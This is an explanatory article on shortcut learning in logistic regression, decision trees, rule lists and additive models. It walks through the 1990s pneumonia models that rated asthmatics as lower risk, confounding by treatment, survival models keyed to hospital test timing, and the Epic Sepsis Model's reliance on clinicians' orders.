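# Shortcut learning in logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists and additive models

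## What is a shortcut, and which models are meant here?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a learned decision rule that works on the data used to build a model but fails elsewhere, because it relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in that data. Researchers mostly study shortcuts in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and chatbots, but they also occur in much simpler statistical models, including some short enough to write on an index card. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, from the 1990s, in which models for predicting death from pneumonia learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

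### An invented example

A predictive model uses facts about a case, called inputs or features, to predict an answer, called the label. It learns from training data, which consists of past cases with recorded answers.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients with a cough have pneumonia. It has records on 1,000 past patients, 200 of whom had the disease. Each record has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient's blood oxygen was low, and whether staff took the chest X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine.

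| Input | "Yes" among the 200 with pneumonia | "Yes" among the 800 without | Patients for whom "yes means pneumonia, no means none" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 160 | 80 | 880 of 1,000 |
| Portable X-ray machine | 180 | 40 | 940 of 1,000 |

The machine predicts pneumonia better than low oxygen does because staff at this hospital wheel it to patients too frail to walk to the X-ray room, and frail patients catch pneumonia more often. The machine is a *spurious cue*, an input whose relation to the label in the training data may not hold where the model is used. Low oxygen is a *core feature*, an input whose relation to the label should hold wherever the model is used, since pneumonia impairs breathing in any hospital. A model that predicts from the machine has learned a *shortcut*.

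At a hospital that X-rays everybody with portable machines, that model will diagnose pneumonia in every patient. It will be right for 20% of them if the disease is equally common there, while the oxygen rule will still be right for 88%.

Whether the machine is the wrong input depends on the task and can't be determined from the table alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds. The water in the background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the water matters and the plumage is spurious. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (water birds spend more time on water) from those created by data collection, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the water-bird pictures. A model can build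 a shortcut on either kind. The paper argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so a correlation's strength doesn't show whether a model should rely on it.

### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally check a model by holding back a random part of their data, training on the rest and scoring the model on the held-back part. This guards against overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training cases, but not against shortcuts. If the hospital holds back 300 of its 1,000 patients at random, the portable machine will be associated with pneumonia among those 300 just as it is among the other 700. The machine rule will get about 282 of the 300 right and the oxygen rule about 264, so a developer who trusts the test will pick the shortcut.

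In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on images from the same source, so testing on such images can't show which rule a model has learned.

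A test under *distribution shift* can tell them apart. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it may come from a new hospital, a later year, another measuring device or a change of policy. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, list all of these as changes of "environment" and conclude that the ordinary random split into training and test data cannot determine whether a rule will remain useful in another environment.

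Medical researchers call the tougher check external validation, and they do not do it often. For *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of the medical literature and found 109 articles that developed a new regression-based prediction model. Only 14 reported testing a model on a different population or time period, not counting random splits. So readers usually can't tell much from a good reported score about whether a model has taken a shortcut. That score is often an *AUC*, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

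### How training chooses a rule

Nearly all the models in this area, classical and deep, learn by some form of *empirical risk minimization*: out of all the rules the model could express, choose the one with the lowest average error on the training data. In symbols, training looks for the rule f that makes

R(f) = (1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

as small as possible. Here n is the number of training cases, xᵢ stands for the inputs of case i and yᵢ for its label, and the loss L measures how bad the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the truth is yᵢ.

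The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the invented hospital, the machine rule has an average loss of 0.06 and the oxygen rule 0.12, so a learner that has to choose between them picks the machine rule, which is correct by this measure. The formula has no term for why an input goes with the label, or for whether it will continue to. Steinmann and colleagues make a similar general point, that shortcuts are open to the learner because it receives cases and labels but no information on how to get from one to the other.

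Models that output probabilities need a finer loss, usually the log-loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For a patient who had pneumonia, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave a 90% chance of it and 2.30 if it gave 10%, so the log-loss penalizes confident errors heavily. Developers often add *regularization*, a penalty on large weights that reduces overfitting. Training then minimizes the average loss plus this penalty.

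### Four kinds of model

*Logistic regression* adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), who describe it as the industry benchmark for predicting loan default in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, write it in two steps:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z is the log-odds of a "yes", that is, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. Training finds the weights β by minimizing the average log-loss. A medical example, with made-up weights:

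z = −3 + 2 × (low oxygen) + 0.7 × (over 65)

For a younger patient with normal oxygen, z is −3 and the chance of pneumonia is 5%. For an older patient with low oxygen, z is −0.3 and the chance is 43%. With the other inputs held constant, adding one unit to an input always multiplies the odds by e raised to that input's weight. Being over 65 has a weight of 0.7, so it roughly doubles the odds (e^0.7 ≈ 2).

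A *decision tree* makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input. The result of each test leads to either another test or a prediction. For example, a tree might first test whether a patient's oxygen is low. If it is, the tree predicts pneumonia. If not, the tree tests whether the patient's temperature is above 39°C, and predicts pneumonia if it is and no pneumonia otherwise.

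A *rule list* is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the form as IF condition 1 THEN label 1, ELSE IF condition 2 THEN label 2, and so on down to a default label. A medical rule list might be: IF low oxygen AND fever THEN pneumonia, ELSE IF age over 80 AND confusion THEN pneumonia, ELSE no pneumonia. The order matters because each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched. In this example, the second rule covers only confused patients over 80 who do not have both low oxygen and fever.

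A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, adds up one learned curve per input. For a yes-or-no outcome:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Logistic regression is the special case of an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. If the curves can bend, an input can matter in one range and not in another. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained on hospital records, the curve for age adds about −0.25 to the risk score for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those 85 and over. Their model is a *GA2M*, which also adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A pair term has to be drawn as a heat map instead of a line, but a person can still inspect it.

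Each of these models has an obvious part where a spurious cue would appear. The portable X-ray machine could appear as a weight in the logistic regression, a test in the tree, a condition in the rule list or a separate curve in the GAM.

### What "readable" means, and who still uses these models

People call these models readable, interpretable or transparent because a person can directly inspect the logic that produces their predictions (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*). A deep network can't be read this way, so its users have to rely on separate explanation methods, which probe the finished model from outside and may misdescribe it.

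Readability is a matter of degree, though. Vidal and Ferry find no universal agreement on what makes a model interpretable, only general agreement that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out, in discussing lending, that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. In *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes. Many models in real use that are called interpretable exceed that limit.

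These models are still in use. Arshi and colleagues estimate that the medical literature up to 2024 contains more than 150,000 articles presenting new regression-based prediction models, and that about 10,000 more appear each year. Their count includes linear and survival regression as well as logistic regression, and it covers publications rather than clinical use, which is surely much rarer. Hospitals do use scoring systems, which are closely related to logistic regression and assign a few whole-number points to each finding. Vidal and Ferry cite the example of APACHE III, a score for the risk of death in intensive care.

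Banking is the other field that relies heavily on these models. More than half of European banks were using AI somewhere in credit scoring by November 2024, yet Schwartz and colleagues report that logistic regression and closely related models are still the main ones used to estimate the probability of default. They attribute this mainly to interpretability, which regulated lenders want and in some cases must have. Supervisors also push for interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand.

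### The term and its neighbours

The term "shortcut learning" comes from a 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Geirhos and colleagues, who set out to show that many separate failures of deep networks were one problem. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. They also listed several older names for the phenomenon, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect".

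In machine learning, "Clever Hans behaviour" means the same thing as "shortcut" does here. The name comes from a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. It could not answer when it could not see a face.

The related term "spurious correlation" describes the data, whereas a shortcut belongs to a model. The hospital's records contain a spurious correlation between portable machines and pneumonia whether or not anyone trains a model on them, and a model that ignores the machine has not learned the shortcut.

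"Confounder" is the most confusing term, because two fields use it differently. In statistics and epidemiology, a confounder is a common cause. In the invented hospital, frailty is the confounder because it leads both to pneumonia and to a bedside X-ray. Machine learning papers often use the word for the misleading input, which here would be the machine. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning, which is how the sections below use it.

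Geirhos and colleagues suspected that all learning systems, including animals, may learn shortcuts, although most of their machine examples were deep networks. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is learning from correlations in general or something particular to deep learning. Lin and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that a linear model cannot use the unstable curves and interactions that a flexible model may pick up, but has no protection when the spurious relationship is linear.

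## What did the pneumonia models learn about asthma?

The asthma case comes from a mid-1990s project on hospital costs, in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described the tool they planned in a 1995 paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A doctor who was unsure whether to admit a patient would enter a few findings, ideally on a sheet of paper, and get a recommendation. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of only about 1% among the patients the model classified as low-risk.

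### Eight methods and 14,199 patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used records from 1987 and 1988 of 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 facts about each patient that might be related to the risk of death, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The team built models with eight methods on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

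| Method | How it predicts | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted findings | 20 findings, 9 pairs of findings |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | Sends each patient down a tree whose branches are probabilities, not yes-or-no tests | 20 findings, 127 parameters |
| Rule learner | Lets many if-then rules vote | 35 to 44 findings, 90 to 427 rules |
| Simple Bayes | Combines findings as if they were unrelated to each other among survivors and among the dead | 20 findings, 136 parameters |
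| Bayesian network plus regression | Searches for the findings most directly linked to death, then fits a logistic regression to them | 9 findings, 10 parameters |
| Bayesian network | Looks up the chance of death in a small network of linked probabilities | 6 findings, 111 parameters |
| Neural network | Passes all the findings through a layer of adjustable units | 46 findings, about 600 parameters |
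| Nearest neighbours | Takes the death rate among the 400 most similar past patients | 46 findings, all the training records |

The researchers used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of those patients had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group had died, compared with about 11% of all patients. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether the researchers selected 10% of the patients or 60%. The neural network did not differ reliably from logistic regression at any selection level. The researchers estimated that showing a difference between logistic regression and the other models would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients.

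The models were meant to help identify patients who could be treated at home, but every patient in the database had been treated in hospital. Both papers acknowledge that the records therefore couldn't show who would have died without hospital care. Cooper and colleagues wrote that using the models required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital could test this assumption, but they considered such an experiment unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They planned instead to study a second group of patients, which included people whose doctors had treated them at home.

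### The rule and where it comes from

Caruana, who had worked on the project's neural networks, reports with colleagues that the rule learner learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The logistic regression had learned the same thing. The rule described the records correctly, but it looked medically wrong to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

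Nobody could read the neural networks to see whether they had learned the same thing about asthma. The team inferred that they had, because the networks had learned from the same data and were at least as good at finding patterns. In a 2017 conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana was only "pretty sure" of it.

The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they decided not to use the networks on patients, mainly because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The team therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, where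 anybody could see the asthma weight and change it.

The project's own papers do not print the asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues, whom Caruana and colleagues cite for the rule learner, list asthma as an input, but neither of their two sample rules uses it. One predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and the other predicts high risk for patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60. The 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues gives the same two examples. It mentions 738 candidate rules without listing them, and refers readers to an earlier article for the weights of the logistic regression.

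The project's later paper, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), doesn't print it either. It covers the second group, 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home, and its models predict severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The data include asthma, but it is not among the 22 inputs in the final rule set or the 102 in the logistic regression. A neural network predicted best, and the paper doesn't mention rejecting neural networks. It estimates that following the network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The estimate again assumes that patients treated in hospital would have done just as well at home, which applies to 132 of the 394 test patients the network would have sent home.

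The evidence for the original rule is Caruana's firsthand account, published about twenty years later, and the explanation of why the team shelved the networks also rests on recollection. The pattern itself is well documented, because it appears in a new published model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the 14,199 records in 2015.

The team also seems to have given up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the larger dataset and by 0.86 to 0.77 on the smaller one. The second gap is sensitive to how Cooper and colleagues trained the logistic regression, which scored 0.83 with 800 training patients but 0.77 with all 1,601, possibly because of how they selected its inputs. The rule-based model, which people could also read, scored 0.851 on the same test, not reliably different from the network's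 0.863.

### What the 2015 model showed

Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger dataset, in which 1,542 patients (10.86%) had died, and kept its original split into training and test patients. Their GA2M had a term for each of the 46 inputs and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. They compared it with a plain GAM, logistic regression, random forests and LogitBoost. The last two combine too many decision trees for anyone to read.

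| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

The differences are small, and much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression may come from how the researchers prepared the inputs. The logistic regression received age and other measurements grouped into ranges set by doctors, such as 55 to 63 years. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

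The best-scoring model also has an asthma term that lowers the predicted risk of death. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care.

The model's terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like the asthmatics, got care earlier and more aggressively. They did not test this, but said that they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. Nobody on the project had noticed either pattern in the 1990s. In the 2017 talk, Caruana said that heart disease and chest pain both had this effect.

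The chest pain term may have a different explanation. Cooper and colleagues' list of the 46 inputs includes what appears to be the same item under the name "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If that is what the hospitals recorded, the input describes a symptom of the current illness and would be little evidence of whether a patient was already under a doctor's care for something else.

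The model also learned from how hospitals kept their records. The database has a 0 wherever a measurement was normal or missing from the patient's notes. Most patients have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage, and the model gives them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. But some of those zeros may be normal results, and the data doesn't distinguish them from missing tests. Insofar as the lower risk comes from missing tests, it is a shortcut, like the portable X-ray machine in the invented hospital. A missing test would no longer suggest good health at a hospital where doctors tested only the patients they were worried about and overlooked others who were ill, and a hospital that tested everybody would have no missing tests.

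Heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes all the normal rates. The model's curve shows high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates. If another hospital entered a normal rate of 80, the model would estimate risk from a part of the curve that isn't based on any patient's data.

The data also don't match the models' intended use. The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor deciding whether to admit somebody may not have all of those findings yet.

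### How treatment can make a danger look like a protection

Caruana and colleagues attribute the asthma pattern to *confounding by treatment*, in which a risk factor looks harmless in the records because patients who have it were treated sooner or more intensively. The name is a little loose, since asthma leads to the treatment, which then affects survival, whereas a confounder would be a common cause of both asthma and survival.

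As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people have pneumonia and half of them also have asthma. Doctors think the asthmatics are in danger, so they give intensive care to 90% of them but to only 20% of the others. For simplicity, suppose the doctors consider nothing else about the patients.

| Care received | Deaths among patients with asthma | Deaths among patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 45 of 900 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
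| Ordinary | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| Either | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

Asthma makes death more likely under both kinds of care, but asthmatics are less likely to die overall because most of them get the more effective kind.

A model for admission decisions has to make its prediction before treatment starts, so treatment is not one of its inputs. All it can learn from here is the bottom row. A logistic regression with asthma as its only input would come out as:

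log-odds of death = −2.11 − 0.55 × (asthma)

The negative weight means that asthma lowers the predicted odds of death by a little over 40%. No other weight would fit these records better. The predictions would also be right for new patients, as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics as they do now.

Suppose the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home. Asthmatics have the lowest predicted risk, so they are sent home first and lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk. If their risk of death rises to the 20% seen under ordinary care, 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 65. More could die, since care at home may be worse than ordinary hospital care. Using the model this way causes the distribution shift that makes it fail.

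### Is the treatment explanation true?

The pneumonia papers contain little evidence about why asthmatics died less often. Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care and that this care lowered their death rate, but they give no figures. None of the 46 inputs records treatment, so the models could not be used to test this explanation. The explanation was an informed guess by the project's doctors. In the 2017 talk, Caruana says the team asked them about the rule at a meeting, and after some thought they said it was probably a true pattern. He recalls them saying that asthmatics were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and probably also came to hospital sooner because they pay more attention to their breathing.

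Later hospital data also show lower death rates among asthmatics admitted with pneumonia, so the pattern is not limited to one database. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish studies, found a similar pattern for COVID-19. The odds of death were 22% lower for patients with asthma than for those without, and 27% lower among hospitalized patients alone.

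It is harder to show that intensive care is the reason. In *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease*, Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues (2011) studied residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who had serious infections with a bacterium that often causes pneumonia. They found no significant difference between patients with and without asthma in how often they went to intensive care or how long they stayed there. But only 11 of the patients had asthma, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

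A study of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is more informative because all of its patients were critically ill. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. If asthmatics did better only because they were more likely to get intensive care, this gap should have disappeared. However, these are raw death rates, sepsis has many causes besides pneumonia, and asthmatics might have reached intensive care earlier in their illness.

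*Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* collects COVID-19 studies with mixed results. In the largest, asthmatics went to intensive care slightly less often than other patients (2.3% against 2.7%) and still died less often (3.1% against 5.4%). In some of the smaller studies, asthmatics died more often.

Another possibility is that asthmatics are less ill when they are admitted to hospital. Terraneo and Centanni (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, 139 of whom had asthma. The asthmatics were nine years younger on average, and their pneumonia was less severe on admission. More of them had been using inhaled steroids (53% against 17%) and antibiotics (32% against 24%). The 1990s data included age and many signs of severity, so the models could at least partly adjust for those, but it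 didn't include steroids or earlier antibiotics.

Admission decisions could add to this. If doctors admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia but send other people with equally mild pneumonia home, the asthmatics in hospital will have milder pneumonia, on average, than the other patients. They would then die less often even if hospital treatment made no difference. All 14,199 patients had been admitted, so their records cannot rule this out.

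*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a national cohort study, found that asthmatics who had pneumonia were 56% more likely to die over a given period than people without asthma. This does not really contradict the pattern, because the comparison group was not made up of pneumonia patients. The result may only show that pneumonia is dangerous.

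On this evidence, the link between asthma and fewer deaths in hospital is real, and treatment is a plausible but unproven explanation for it. If hospital care explains all of the link, asthmatics sent home would lose the protection, but if inhaled steroids explain some of it, they would keep that part and the model would be partly right about them. None of these studies compares similar asthmatics treated at home and in hospital, so they can't show how much of the link depends on hospital care. The case against using the asthma term to send people home holds either way, because the model had no data on what happens to asthmatics at home.

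### Right for an insurer, wrong for an admission decision

Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is a mistake only for some purposes. An insurance company might use the same model to set prices, or to decide how much money to put aside for the future care of patients who survive. It needs to know how many patients will die given the care they will actually get. In the invented example, that figure is 6.5% for asthmatics, and an insurer that raised it because asthma is dangerous would overestimate deaths. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know the risk of death without hospital care, and 6.5% is far too low an estimate of that.

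Asthma is a spurious cue for the admission decision but a useful input for the insurer, even though both use the same data, model and weight. The insurer can rely on it because its forecasts don't affect how doctors treat asthmatics. If treatment changed for some other reason, the insurer's forecasts would start to fail too.

In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's intended use. This was his impression from long experience, and he did not offer a count. As an extreme case, he described a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway, whom a model would rate as low-risk because such patients usually get excellent care.

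He also described a case in which the data contain no answer. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, its records can't show what would happen to those patients without the aspirin. The same would be true in the invented example if doctors had given intensive care to all 1,000 asthmatics. The records would include no asthmatics under ordinary care, so no model could estimate from them that the risk under ordinary care was 20%.

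## Which other classical models have been caught relying on spurious cues?

Besides the pneumonia models, researchers have documented classical models that rely on spurious cues in medicine, flu forecasting, text classification and image recognition.

| What the model predicts | Type of model | Cue | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, from one kind of laboratory test | Logistic regression and GAMs | When and how often doctors order the test | Compared models that used the timing with models that used the result |
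| Sepsis (Epic Sepsis Model, version 1) | Logistic regression | Doctors' own orders for tests and treatment | Scored only the predictions that came before doctors acted |
| Flu activity (Google Flu Trends) | Linear regression | Searches that rise every winter, or when flu is in the news | Compared the estimates with official figures |
| The topic of a newsgroup post | Naive Bayes | Message headers and signatures | Looked at the most influential words, then deleted the headers |
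| Whether a photograph shows a horse | Fisher vector classifier | A source tag in the corner | Mapped which pixels mattered, then cut the tag out or pasted it in |

The evidence is strongest for the horse classifier, because its prediction changed when researchers changed only the tag. It is weakest for Google Flu Trends, where critics had to infer the cue from the pattern of errors.

### The timing of hospital tests

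The 2015 pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, perhaps because their doctors had seen no reason to order the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for similar patterns in 272 laboratory tests. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and tried to predict which patients would still be alive three years later, as about 95% were.

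They started with logistic regressions that used a patient's age, sex and race, and whether the patient had had a particular test, but not its result. For 233 of the 272 tests, having the test was significantly associated with survival. Usually, patients who had had the test were less likely to survive. For example, the odds of death were 45% higher for patients who had had a white blood cell count than for patients of the same age, sex and race who had not. For 22 tests, patients who had had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol measurements and a blood test for prostate cancer, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

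The researchers then fitted generalized additive models to compare a test's result with its timing. The result was the measured value and any "high" or "low" flag attached to it. The timing was the hour and weekday of the order and the number of hours since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. Additive models suit this comparison because very low and very high white cell counts are both signs of illness, which a straight line can't represent.

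The survival rates for white blood cell counts show how much information the timing carries:

| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
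| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and rarely repeat a count within a day unless they are worried. The hour of the test reflects a doctor's judgement that appears nowhere else in the data, though it has no effect on the patient's health. Part of the pattern arises because early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to involve inpatients, but the hour still predicted survival after the researchers accounted for this.

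For 118 of the 174 tests where timing or the result improved on age, sex and race in predicting survival, timing was the better predictor. This figure comes from models that used two consecutive tests per patient, and so could use the interval between them. The interval was the best single predictor more often than any other variable. In models with only one test per patient, the hour or weekday was the best single predictor for 48% of tests, and the value or flag for 51%. How soon doctors repeat a test therefore seems to matter more than what time of day they order it.

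As with asthma, whether timing is a spurious cue depends on what the model is for. Agniel and colleagues object to treating it as noise. They suggest that insurers could use it to forecast life expectancy or costs. For 127 of the 210 tests with two-test models, the best model used both timing and result. But they warn that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals where they built it, because other hospitals have different routines.

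The study establishes that the cue is strong, common and easy for a regression or an additive model to use. It does not document an actual failure, because it didn't test the models at another hospital. The models were also deliberately simple, and one that knew each patient's diagnoses and medicines might have relied less on timing. The researchers made their data available so that others could continue the work.

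### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that used doctors' behaviour in much the same way. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score suggests a risk of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a penalized (regularized) logistic regression. Epic built it on data from three healthcare organizations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

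Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model had 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. Among them were orders for antibiotics, which predict sepsis well because doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have a serious infection. These orders are much less helpful as an early warning, since by then the doctor already suspects the problem.

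The label had a similar flaw. According to a University of Michigan article, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, said Epic had in effect trained it to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognize and when.

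In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to the official American ones. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset rather than to an error in Epic's analysis.

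That test shows that the model did badly at Michigan, but not why. Kamran and colleagues, at the same hospital, came closer to isolating the cue. They calculated the AUC on 77,582 stays several times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They also trained another penalized logistic regression for comparison, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but not doctors' orders.

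| Predictions that counted | AUC of the Epic model | AUC of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | not reported |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of them before the patient met the criteria. When only the predictions made before the first of these orders counted, the Epic model did slightly worse than guessing. It caught one sepsis case in five, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis.

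Becker's Hospital Review quotes study co-author Jenna Wiens as suspecting that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. The comparison model's results only partly support this. That model had no orders among its inputs, yet its AUC also fell, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's drop could therefore have another cause, such as the limited data available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop to both limited data and reliance on the orders.

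A model with this weakness can still do some good. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that in a randomized comparison, emergency patients whose doctors saw the model's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who got the usual care. A randomized comparison is better evidence of benefit than an AUC. A warning that mostly repeats what doctors suspect might still prompt them to act faster. The model may also have worked better in MetroHealth's emergency department than on the wards in Michigan.

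Epic started work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Corporate documents obtained by the health news site STAT and described in its article *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees instead of regression. These are many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

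The largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92, and still between 0.80 and 0.90 when counting only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The old version, running silently alongside the new one, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before the onset of sepsis, so Michigan's 0.63 is at the low end of what hospitals could expect from it.

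The new version appears to depend far less on doctors having already acted. Epic changed the type of model, the inputs and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and all four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so we can't tell from the results which change helped. The label still depends on doctors' actions, because the study's definition of sepsis requires that doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed is therefore labelled as not having it.

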